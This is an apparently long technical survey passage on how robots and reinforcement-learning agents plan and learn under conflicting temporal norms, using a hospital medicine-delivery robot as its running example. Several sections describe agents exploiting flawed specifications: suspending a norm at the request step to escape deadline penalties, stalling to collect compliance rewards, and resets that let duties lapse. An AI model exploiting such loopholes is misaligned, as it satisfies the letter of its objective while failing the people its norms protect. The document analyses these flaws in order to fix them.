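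The **greatest lateness** suits norms where long delays are much worse than short ones, or where the ward wants to be sure nobody is forgotten. Time robustness in continuous time also measures the greatest lateness when a delivery is late, so this score shares the weakness of the minimum. A planner can reduce this weakness by comparing the second-greatest lateness when two plans have the same greatest lateness, then the third, and so on. In the example with the broken lift, the planner would then still try to deliver the other doses on time.

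A hybrid score is necessary when the robot may skip a delivery. The simplest one adds the minutes of lateness to a fixed penalty K for each skipped delivery. Suppose a trip to a distant bed would make two other deliveries 15 minutes late each. With K = 20, skipping the distant bed adds less to the score than the 30 minutes of lateness, so the robot skips it. With K = 60, it makes the trip. K is therefore the total lateness, in minutes, that the ward would accept for other patients to avoid one missed dose.

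The penalty for skipping a delivery is the same when the delivery is very late, so with K = 60, skipping a dose that would arrive 70 minutes late gets a smaller penalty than bringing it. Temporal relaxation has this problem after only 11 minutes in the ward example, since a delivery beyond the limit scores 1 whether or not the robot ever makes it. For medicine that the patient still needs, K has to be larger than any delay that could occur.

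## Planning when not every norm can be kept

A lateness score ranks completed deliveries. Choosing the robot's next move also requires knowing how each action affects the chance of being late. Planners usually calculate this by combining the automaton for a norm with an MDP of the robot and its surroundings.

### From a formula to a policy

Suppose the robot is in the lobby with a medicine when a request comes, and this time it has only 3 minutes. It can try the lift, which takes it to the bed within a minute with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in the lobby. It can also take the ramp, which always takes 2 minutes. The planner works in three steps:

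1. It translates the norm G(*request* → F≤3 *deliver*) into an automaton. This one has five states: "no open request", an open request that is 0, 1 or 2 minutes old, and "violated".
2. It builds the product, whose states pair a state of the MDP with a state of the automaton. Whenever the robot moves, the automaton reads the labels of the new state and moves too. The actions and probabilities come from the MDP.
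3. It computes the policy for the product that gives the highest probability of keeping the norm.

The MDP has four states: *start* (the lobby at the moment of the request), *lobby*, *ramp* and *bed*. That makes 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, but only nine can occur. For example, the robot is never at the bed with an open request.

| Position | State of the automaton | Best action | Probability of keeping the norm |
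|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 minutes old | lift or ramp | 1 |
| lobby | 1 minute old | ramp | 1 |
| ramp | 1 minute old | continue | 1 |
| lobby | 2 minutes old | lift | 0.7 |
| ramp | 2 minutes old | continue | 1 |
| bed | no open request | stay | 1 |
| lobby, ramp or bed | violated | any | 0 |

In the lobby at minute 1, the lift would meet the deadline with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, while the ramp would certainly meet it. A minute later the ramp is too slow, so the robot should try the lift. Since the best action in the lobby depends on the age of the request, the robot runs the automaton while it moves and looks up its action in the product.

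Norms over infinite traces need a different kind of automaton. Tumova and colleagues explain in their survey that the automaton in a product with an MDP generally has to be deterministic, and that some LTL formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often.

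The planner then looks for end components, which are parts of the product where the robot can stay forever and keep returning to every state. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from the first set and at least one from the second. The highest probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component, and a linear program can compute it. In the example, the bed with no open request is an accepting end component.

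### When the best probability is zero

If the ramp is closed, the robot can try the lift three times before the deadline, so it delivers on time with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. If a new request in the lobby follows each delivery, the probability that the first 100 deliveries are all on time is about 6.5 percent, and the probability that every delivery in an endless run is on time is zero. A robot that never leaves the lobby also keeps the norm with probability zero, so a planner that maximizes this probability scores the two robots equally.

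Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the agent has zero probability of obeying all its norms. Under this definition, even a single norm can produce a conflict, for example when a robot must rely on an unreliable lift to obey it.

### Paying to suspend a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot suspend a norm for a step, at a penalty equal to the norm's weight *w*. The automaton reads the new labels as usual while the robot keeps the norm, but stays in its current state during a suspended step. The planner discounts later penalties with the factor γ. Kasenberg describes the same penalty as the discounted size of the smallest set of steps whose deletion leaves a trace that satisfies the formula. The total is the sum of the separate norms' penalties, each multiplied by the norm's weight.

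The algorithm has four parts:

1. It builds one product from the MDP and the automata of all the norms. Each ordinary action appears once for every combination of keeping and suspending, so four norms give 16 versions of it. An extra state before the start lets the robot suspend a norm at the very first step.
2. It finds the accepting end components and computes the lowest expected cost of staying in each one forever. For this it uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates the cost of each state from the costs of the states that can follow.
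3. It computes the lowest expected cost from all other states and rules out actions after which no accepting component is reachable.
4. While the robot acts, it repeatedly reinterprets its past choices to keep or suspend.

In the second part, the behaviour with the lowest penalty may avoid a state that the robot must visit infinitely often. Kasenberg and Scheutz can solve this by making the robot act at random with a small probability. In all their tests, however, searching again for end components using only the lowest-penalty actions was enough.

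The robot can reinterpret its past choices because keeping or suspending a norm changes nothing in the world. After each step, it works out which automaton states fit what has happened, and which past choices lead to each state with the lowest penalty. It then adopts the state with the lowest sum of past penalty and expected future penalty. If the lift fails to come, the robot can decide afterwards which minutes to count as suspended.

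### Four tests with a vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the algorithm on a simulated vacuum robot in two rooms, with γ = 0.99. The robot's norms are to keep all rooms clean (weight 1), to avoid damaging itself (200), to prevent injury to humans (40,000) and not to talk to people while they are speaking (5). Each scenario uses one more of these norms than the previous one.

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Rejected alternative |
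|---|---|---|---|
| A person keeps making messes | cleans, and suspends the cleaning norm to recharge | not reported | run out of power and never clean again |
| A puddle would damage the robot | waits three steps for it to dry | 2.9701 | vacuum it: 200 |
| Broken glass, and no way to warn the person | vacuums it despite the damage | 200 | leave it for one step: at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the person is on the phone | interrupts the call and leaves the glass | 103.96 | vacuum it: 200 |

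The cost of waiting for the puddle is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801. The figure of 5,001 is 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 × 0.125, where 0.125 is the probability per step that the person walks into the other room.

In the last scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, who is still talking with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is only 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The other 100 is the penalty for never cleaning up the glass, 1/(1 − 0.99). The decision is therefore sensitive to the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.995, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would be 200 and the total would be 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though the norms and their weights are the same.

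Kasenberg reports that the results matched the researchers' intuitions. But the researchers also chose the weights, so the tests show that the algorithm follows its weights sensibly, not where a hospital would get them. Kasenberg also describes an algorithm that infers weights from observed behaviour, though it would presumably learn the staff's bad habits too.

### What suspension does to a deadline

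The four vacuum norms have no deadlines, but the ward's norm has a 10-minute deadline, and each suspended step pauses the count. If the robot delivers at minute 13, the automaton can read only nine of the twelve minutes between the request and the delivery without reaching "violated". The robot has to suspend the other three, which adds a penalty of 3*w* before discounting.

However, the robot can incur a lower penalty by suspending the norm at minute 0, the only step at which *request* is true. The automaton then never reads the request and stays in "no open request". The robot incurs the penalty *w* only once, however late the medicine is. Because of reinterpretation, the robot can even make this choice after the deadline. A robot that can no longer arrive before minute 12 then has no reason to deliver at all.

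This can be fixed with a label, *waiting*, that is true in every minute from the request until the delivery. The norm becomes G(*waiting* → F≤10 *deliver*), which is equivalent to the original on a full trace, but suspending one step no longer removes the request.

| Medicine arrives at minute | Cost if *request* is true only at minute 0 | Cost if *waiting* stays true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
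| 11 | *w* | *w* |
| 13 | *w* | 3*w* |
| 60 | *w* | 50*w* |
| never | *w* | no upper limit |

These costs exclude discounting. With γ = 0.99, the robot would suspend the last three minutes of the late delivery, because later steps add less to the cost, and the total would be about 2.69*w*. The cost of never delivering could not exceed 100*w*. With a separate norm for each bed, the undiscounted cost is the total lateness in minutes multiplied by the weight.

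The same care applies to the quiet norm. If the label *night* stays true until morning, G(*night* → *quiet*) penalizes the robot for every noisy minute.

Other planners deliberately use a fixed penalty for each violation. *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, gives every norm a deadline and a single penalty, and looks for the plan with the highest value of achieved goals minus penalties. The penalty is the same whether the agent acts a minute late or never. The agent complies by *starting* the required action before the deadline, so a robot that sets out in time complies however late it arrives.

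### Planning for the least violation

The idea of deleting steps from a trace comes from earlier work on deterministic planning. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, consider a car that must reach its destination even if it has to break traffic rules. They measure the violation of a rule by the total duration of the steps one would have to delete to satisfy it, weighted by the rule's priority. Among the routes with the least violation, the planner picks the fastest. It builds a network of randomly sampled positions, and its solution converges to the best one as the number of samples grows.

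In one simulation by Reyes Castro and colleagues, two obstacles blocked the right lane. When the car was penalized only for driving in the wrong direction, it returned to its lane between them. The researchers then added a penalty of 10 for each crossing of the dotted centre line, and the car stayed in the left lane until it had passed both obstacles, for a total violation of 84.1 instead of 87.4. They also ran the planner on a golf cart in Singapore, and the cart overtook a stalled car at about 10 kilometres per hour. Their rules restrict only single moves, so deleting one step cannot remove the event that triggers a later duty.

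*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) attaches a reward to each whole formula and finds the trace with the highest total. The method needs only one search, in a weighted product, whereas trying every subset of *n* formulas would take up to 2^*n* searches. But G(*request* → F≤10 *deliver*) becomes false at the first late delivery, so the robot loses the entire reward for that formula and further late deliveries don't lower the total. This scoring suits a norm such as "never enter the operating theatre" better than a duty that recurs forty times a shift.

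### Weights or a strict order

If the weights of violations are added up, many small violations can outweigh a grave one. With the vacuum robot's weights and no discounting, 40,001 steps with a dirty room count as worse than an injury. A strict, or lexicographic, order prevents this by comparing plans on the most important norm first and using the next norm only to break ties.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) applies such an order to norms written in LTLf. Its example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds people in its way. The robot can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a horn, which annoys them and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Avoiding danger ranks first, avoiding annoyance second and prompt delivery third, so the robot asks them to move. For an urgent delivery, the designer ranks promptness above avoiding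 annoyance, and the robot uses the horn unless it is near the theatre.

A strict order can also lead to absurd choices. If punctuality ranks above quiet, the robot will wake the whole ward to avoid being a minute late. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that come in degrees, and lateness comes in degrees.

Weights can sometimes reproduce a strict order. As Tůmová and colleagues point out, rewards of 4, 2 and 1 for three formulas do so, since 4 is more than 2 + 1. This works because each formula earns its reward at most once. When the robot is penalized at every step, the smaller penalties can add up to more than any fixed weight, unless discounting limits them. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a norm of weight 1 can never exceed 100, so a dirty room can never outweigh immediate damage to the vacuum robot.

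The choice between weights and a strict order matters most under uncertainty. With weights of 200 and 40,000, the vacuum robot accepts certain damage to prevent an injury only if the injury has a probability above about 0.5 percent. Under a strict order, it would accept the damage to remove a one-in-a-million risk of injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the general result that an infinitesimal gain in the first priority beats a large gain in the second. On the ward, every trip carries some risk of bumping into someone, so if avoiding collisions ranks strictly first and the robot is safest at its charger, it will stay there. Under a strict order, the lower norms would also hardly ever affect the plan, because they only break ties and probabilities are rarely exactly equal.

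Several planners combine the two approaches or adjust the order:

- Reyes Castro and colleagues rank classes of rules strictly and use weights within a class. In their car example, driving on the sidewalk is worse than any amount of driving in the wrong lane, but the direction rule and the dotted line can be traded against each other. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines minimum-violation planning with the same mixture.
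- *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order depend on the context. Quiet could rank first at night and speed first in an emergency. If both contexts apply, a ranking of the contexts decides.
- *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies strict orders to systems with chance and temporal constraints. With such a mixture of costs, a ward could minimize the greatest lateness first and the total lateness second.
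- *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) treats one temporal formula as the objective and another as a constraint. A ward could use a constraint to cap the probability of a collision and then maximize punctuality, which would get the robot away from its charger.

For the ward, combining classes and weights seems the most sensible. Physical harm belongs in its own class, with a cap on its probability, while minutes of lateness and minutes of noise can be weighed against each other.

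### Discounting, size and unknown probabilities

At γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away counts about 0.37 as much as one now, so the robot would choose to be late for two patients in 100 minutes' time over being late for one now. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that discounting future wrongs is debatable, but it keeps the total cost finite. They object to the alternatives because a fixed planning horizon also neglects later violations, and minimizing the average cost per step over an endless run ignores temporary violations altogether.

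Planning on a ward has a natural horizon because a shift ends after 480 minutes. The designer can then drop discounting, but the best action will also depend on how much of the shift is left.

The second objection is that the method scales poorly. Kasenberg and Scheutz state that the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, and that it soon becomes intractable. With 100 positions on the map, the 1,728 combinations of automaton states for three beds become 172,800 product states, and each action has eight versions. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to select the norms likely to matter.

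Two recent planners reduce the work of planning in other ways. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) first tries to satisfy every rule and looks for the least violation only if that fails. *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (2025) uses A\*, a search guided by an estimate of how far it is from the goal. It also lets users set penalties for substitutes. If a supermarket trip for bread and ice cream is impossible, the penalty is 5 for buying the bread at a bakery, 7 for buying the ice cream at the nearest shop, and 12 for doing without ice cream. Suspension can only delete steps, whereas this method could let a ward specify a substitute such as "a nurse fetches the medicine".

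The third objection is that the planner must know the transition probabilities, and Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that in practice it rarely does. With the ramp closed, a robot that puts the probability of getting the lift at 0.7 predicts that 97.3 percent of deliveries will be on time. If the true probability is 0.4, only 78.4 percent will be.

*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) plans for the worst case the agent considers possible, without using probabilities. In one example, moving right may lead to a violation of cost 2, while staying put certainly costs 1, so the agent stays put. An agent that minimized expected cost would move right if the chance of the cost-2 violation were below one half. A robot can also learn from experience to pursue its goals while minimizing violations, as the agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*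 (2026) does.

### Explaining why the robot broke a norm

When a robot breaks a norm on purpose, people will want to know why. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that answers such questions in English. In the paper's example, a robot must buy a pair of glasses and a watch but has enough money for only one. A stronger norm forbids stealing, so the robot buys only the glasses.

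If the user asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the program constructs a plan in which it does and compares the violations in the two plans. The robot answers that it could have done so, but would have broken more important rules. On request, it describes the alternative plan and names the rule against stealing. The user can also ask what the robot would do under a different set of norms, and then put those norms into effect.

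This kind of answer is easiest to give under a strict order. Grandi and colleagues point out that one value, or one set of equally ranked values, always decides between two plans. A program can compare two given plans in polynomial time, although deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. With weights, the explanation may have to be a sum. The vacuum robot left the broken glass because 103.96 is less than 200, and most of the 103.96 comes from the discount factor, which would be hard to justify to someone who had to avoid the glass.

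The language part of the dialogue system handles only norms with a single "always" or "eventually" and no time bound, so a nurse could not use it to ask about the 10-minute deadline. New norms also take priority over old ones by default. If a patient told the robot "you must not leave", that norm would take priority over every delivery on the ward. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms permanent. The ward would also need to restrict who can add norms.

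## Learning to keep norms that depend on history

A robot on a new ward does not know the transition probabilities that the planners need. It can instead use reinforcement learning to find a good policy by trial and error.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the program moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

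r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Nothing in this rule refers to events before s.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Suppose the robot's state records only its position and whether it is carrying medicine. When it is at the charger with medicine, it can visit bed 4 or stay. If the patient asked a few minutes ago, the visit earns 10 points. If not, the robot wakes the patient and loses 6 points. The patient has asked in half the cases.

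Both cases share one table entry, so the estimate for a visit settles near 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2, while staying is worth 0. The robot learns to visit every time and wakes someone on half of its trips. More training doesn't help, because 2 is the correct average for that entry. A robot that knew about the request would visit only when asked and average 5 points.

A reward is non-Markovian if it depends on the history and not only on the current state and action. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, use a remedy that goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) and that Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) developed for LTLf:

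1. The designer writes each such reward as a pair (φ, r). The agent receives r at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula φ.
2. A program translates φ into a deterministic automaton and runs it while the agent acts.
3. The agent's state now includes the automaton's state. Whether the agent receives r depends only on whether the automaton is in an accepting state, so the reward has become Markovian.

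The enlarged states are the same as those of the product used in planning, but the robot can learn without building the product or knowing its probabilities. It only needs the automaton's current state as an extra observation. An optimal policy for the enlarged problem is also optimal for the original one.

Static rules don't need this extra memory. The method in Neufeld (2024), *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, counts the violations that each action causes in each state, and the agent learns to keep the count low. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this method neglects temporal norms.

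### A reward machine for the delivery

A *reward machine*, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at every transition instead of accepting or rejecting a trace. In its simplest form, it has a finite set of states, an initial state, and a rule that gives the next state and a number for each current state and label set. This one expresses the 10-minute norm:

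| Current state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no open request | *request* without *deliver* | 0 | 0 |
| no open request | anything else | no open request | 0 |
| *k*, from 0 to 8 | no *deliver* | *k* + 1 | 0 |
| 9 | no *deliver* | overdue | −1 |
| overdue | no *deliver* | overdue | −1 |
| 0 to 9, or overdue | *deliver* | no open request | 0 |

It has 12 states, like the automaton for the norm, but the robot can leave "overdue" by delivering. On the late delivery, the machine runs as follows:

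| Minute | 0 | 1–9 | 10 | 11–12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | *request* | none | none | none | *deliver* |
| State afterwards | 0 | 1 to 9 | overdue | overdue | no open request |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 each | 0 |

The total is −3, one point for each minute of lateness. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total from the request is about −0.94.

The robot now has separate table entries for "lobby, request 2 minutes old" and "lobby, request 8 minutes old", so it can learn a different action for each. But it learns slowly, because the first late episode changes only the entry for the last step before the penalty, and each further episode carries the information back by at most one step. The penalty cannot affect the choice at minute 0 until the robot has been late at least ten times. Toro Icarte and colleagues speed this up by using the known machine to reuse experience. From a lift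 ride with a 2-minute-old request, the robot can also work out what the same ride would lead to if the request were 7 minutes old.

### Restraining bolts

In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that makes a droid obey. De Giacomo and colleagues use the name for a set of LTLf formulas with rewards that a designer adds to an agent that already has rewards for its own task. The agent learns to maximize the sum of both sets of rewards.

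The bolt can have its own sensors. In a party task like the one later used to test masks, the bolt tracks each guest's identity, age and items, and passes only the automaton state and the reward to the robot. After about a minute of simulation with two guests, the robot had learned to serve each guest one drink and one snack. De Giacomo and colleagues also attached one bolt to two agents with different abilities in the video game Breakout, and both learned to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

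They conclude that the automaton state is the only extra information the agent needs, but their proof has a gap. They correctly note that the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the bolt's next sensor readings. They then treat the next readings as independent of the current ones, which doesn't follow. Suppose only the bolt can detect whether a patient is asleep, and the norm forbids waking patients. A patient who is asleep now will probably still be asleep in a minute, so the robot would benefit from knowing that the patient is asleep, but the automaton state may not include this information. The result holds if the robot's own state and the automaton state together contain everything relevant to what happens next.

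### How rewarding compliance backfires

A compliance formula is also true when nobody requests anything, so a bolt that rewards compliance gives the agent a reward at every step without a violation. The agent can then collect more reward by prolonging the episode. Neufeld and colleagues saw this in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles.

They explain the problem with a merchant who collects resources and sells them at a market. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. The norm G(*tree* → ¬*extract*) forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays r for each step of compliance. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits, and has three main options:

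- **Obey:** fight free, extract ore at step 2 and unload it at step 10.
- **Take the wood too:** extract wood at step 4 as well, and unload both at step 10.
- **Stall:** try to flee, which never works, until the episode ends after 15 attempts with a penalty of 50.

Their discounted values are

V(obey) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

V(stall) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

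For obeying to beat taking the wood, rγ⁴ must exceed 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

r > 50 + 100γ⁶,

which is 103.1 for γ = 0.9.

For obeying to beat stalling, the five extra payments from step 10 to step 14 must be worth less than what the merchant gives up by stalling:

r(γ¹⁰ + … + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵.

With γ = 0.9, the left side is 1.428r and the right side is 85.66, so r must be below 60.0. But r must also be above 103.1, so no value works. Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.8 would allow any r between 76.2 and 123.3, but Neufeld and colleagues object that the designer may already have tuned γ for the merchant's main task.

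The published lower bound is wrong, however, because the formula for V(wood) subtracts only the payment at step 4. Once the merchant has taken wood, G(*tree* → ¬*extract*) is false for the rest of the trace, so the original bolt would withhold all six payments from step 4 to step 9. The correct lower bound is therefore 103.1 / (1 + γ + … + γ⁵), or about 22.0, and any r between 22.0 and 60.0 works. The published bound is right only for a bolt that resets after each violation.

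Stalling is still a danger, because if the merchant could stall without limit, the upper bound would fall to 21.6 and again no reward would work.

### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues solve this with the *normative restraining bolt*, which pairs each violation specification with a penalty. The merchant then receives nothing for a step without a violation. Stalling is worth −50γ¹⁵ and obeying is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰, so obeying is better than stalling whatever the penalty. The penalty for taking wood still has to exceed 103.1, but it no longer has an upper bound.

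Violation specifications begin with F, so they stay true after the first breach. If the automaton stayed in its accepting state, the agent could not avoid further penalties by behaving better. The bolt therefore resets the automaton after each violation:

- For a punctual or achievement obligation, it returns the automaton to its initial state.
- For a maintenance obligation, it returns the automaton to the state before the violation, because the obligation is still in force. A robot that makes noise for five minutes at night receives five penalties.

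One case study tests a deadline. Once the merchant is at home, it must visit the market before sunset. The violation specification is

F(*home* ∧ (¬*market* U *sundown*)),

with a penalty of 50. Without any norms, the merchant learns to take the route with the most resources and to fight the bandits on the way. With this norm, after 5,000 training episodes, it takes a shorter and less profitable route and arrives by sunset.

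The bolt can also express a permission by adding a reward that cancels a penalty. In another test, the merchant loses 100 points whenever it takes wood, but gets them back if it had no wood in its inventory. The merchant takes wood exactly once.

On the ward, if the medicine has not arrived when *time-up* becomes true at minute 11, the robot receives its penalty and the automaton resets to its initial state. From then on, the bolt gives the robot no reason to deliver the medicine. The reward machine above avoids this problem by staying in "overdue" until the delivery.

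### Two pending duties, one penalty

The automaton for an achievement violation with an event deadline has three states: "nothing pending", "pending" and "violated". Suppose two patients ask for medicine before the doctor's round, and the labels do not distinguish between them. The first request moves the automaton to "pending", and the second leaves it there. If the robot brings nothing, it receives one penalty when the round begins, the same as if only one patient had asked.

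This way of counting makes sense for the merchant, because *home* is true at every step the merchant spends there, and a merchant who waits at home for three steps should not have to visit the market three times. It is wrong for patients, because the robot can ignore the second patient without penalty.

Resetting the automaton after a violation also causes a problem with clock deadlines. If requests come at minutes 0 and 4, and each must be met within 10 minutes, the counting automaton tracks only the older one. This works only if the first violation is final. When the robot misses the deadline at minute 10, the reset erases both requests, so the robot receives no penalty for missing the deadline at minute 14.

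A separate formula for each bed solves both problems, at the cost of a larger table.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

When norms conflict, finding suitable penalties by trial and error becomes tedious. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the *ordered normative restraining bolt*, in which the designer ranks the norms and a program computes the penalties. Each norm becomes a separate objective with its own Q-table, which estimates the discounted number of future violations. The agent's original task is another objective, and the agent chooses the action with the best weighted sum across all objectives.

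The ranking is a strict order over the norms' expected discounted violations. The program finds the penalties in three steps:

1. Convex hull value iteration finds every policy that is optimal for at least one choice of positive penalties. It works like ordinary value iteration but stores a set of value vectors for each state, with one entry per objective, instead of a single number.
2. The program selects the policy from this set that is best according to the ranking.
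3. A linear program finds the penalties with the smallest sum for which the selected policy beats every other policy in the set by a small margin. The agent's own task keeps a weight of 1.

The agent then learns with these penalties. Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the penalties minimizes discounted violations in order of priority. The proof does not cover a policy whose training is unfinished. As in planning, discounting makes later violations count for less.

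In the conflict case, the merchant's most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area. With only the norm to avoid dangerous areas, the merchant circles near home until the episode ends. With both norms, it crosses one dangerous area, arrives before sunset, and avoids another dangerous area even though the path through it has more resources.

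Computing the two penalties for a small map took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and used just under 256 GB of memory. The number of policies in the first step can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each automaton multiplies the number of states.

Because each norm has its own Q-table, the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. The designer may then have to solve the linear program again, but does not have to repeat the first step. But the remaining tables still describe what happens under the old policy, so the new behaviour may not be optimal without more training.

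### Why the more important norm can have the smaller penalty

In the conflict case, the penalty is 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, although the market norm ranks higher. This is possible because the linear program looks for the smallest penalties that produce the right policy. A simplified version without discounting shows how it works. Let r₁ be the penalty for missing the market and r₂ the penalty for each dangerous area:

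| Policy | Task reward | Market missed | Dangerous areas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | yes | 0 | −r₁ |
| Cross one dangerous area | 45 | no | 1 | 45 − r₂ |
| Cross two dangerous areas | 100 | no | 2 | 100 − 2r₂ |

According to the ranking, the merchant should cross one dangerous area. This beats crossing two if r₂ is more than 55, which is the extra profit on the longer route. It beats staying near home if r₁ is more than r₂ − 45, which is just over 10 when r₂ is just over 55. The market norm needs only a small penalty because selling goods at the market already earns points.

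The penalties therefore depend on the routes' rewards and do not measure how important the norms are. If both routes earned 25 points less, the ranking would be the same and r₂ would stay at 55, but r₁ would rise to 35. On a ward, the designer would have to recompute the penalties whenever the rewards for the robot's ordinary work changed.

### From tables to neural networks

A Q-table becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace the table with a neural network that receives the automaton states as extra inputs. They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts too.

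One norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and another forbids eating ghosts. The norm with the deadline has priority, so the best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost. The table compares two learning methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, and a deep Q-network (DQN) approximates the Q-table.

| Norms | Method | Deadline violations per game | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
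|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| deadline only | PPO | 0.06 | not reported | 83% |
| deadline and ban | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |
| deadline and ban | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |

PPO comes close to the ideal compromise, while DQN mostly obeys the wrong norm. In these tests, the network received a list of features, such as the positions of the ghosts. When DQN received images instead, it could learn the deadline alone, but not together with the ban. The researchers attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty. The delivery norm poses the same difficulty, since its penalty comes ten steps after the request.

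Convex hull value iteration is not feasible for a game of this size, so they search for penalties by testing 100 combinations and training five policies for each. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single core, so the search for the conflicting norms takes about 2,500 core-hours. When they tried the search on the merchant, it found different penalties but the same policy.

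They also weaken the strict ranking to avoid the problem of the robot that never leaves its charger. Their score multiplies compliance with each norm by a power of a number b, with higher powers for more important norms. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking. With a moderate b, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight increase in violations of a major one.

### Violations during training

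Unlike the masks described earlier, a restraining bolt does not block any actions, so the robot has to break norms to learn how much reward it loses. The merchant trained for 5,000 to 10,000 episodes, and no hospital would accept that many practice deliveries with real patients. De Giacomo and colleagues assume that the agent learns in a simulator, so the simulator has to reproduce the lifts, corridors and patients accurately. They do not guarantee that the trained agent will satisfy the formulas, because a designer can attach a formula it cannot satisfy.

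In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) make the norm a constraint instead of a penalty. Their algorithm looks for the highest-reward policy that satisfies a formula such as "with probability at least 0.95, deliver within 10 steps". The ward would choose a probability, which is easier to discuss with a doctor than a penalty of 57.5. But the algorithm may find only a locally optimal policy. Its policies also depend only on the current state, with no automaton to track history, so the designer would have to add the age of the request to the state by hand.

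### When no amount of training is enough

Ideally, a designer could choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and the learning method would be guaranteed to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples needed would depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that such a guarantee with polynomially many samples is possible only for formulas with a finite horizon, whose truth is always settled after some fixed number of steps.

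Their argument uses two environments that look alike. Suppose a door has two buttons. Each press of one opens the door with probability p, each press of the other locks it forever with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. A robot that always presses the right button will eventually get in with probability 1, and one that always presses the wrong button never will. But the robot cannot tell the buttons apart until it has seen one of them work. The chance of seeing this within N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.1 percent for a million presses and p of one in a billion. For any N, a small enough p makes this chance as small as one likes, and the robot can then do no better than guess.

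F *deliver* has this problem because the robot may need any number of presses to get in. F≤10 *deliver*, evaluated from a single request, does not have it because 10 steps are enough to determine whether the formula is true. The full norm G(*request* → F≤10 *deliver*) has an infinite horizon on an endless run, but over a 480-minute shift, 480 steps are enough.

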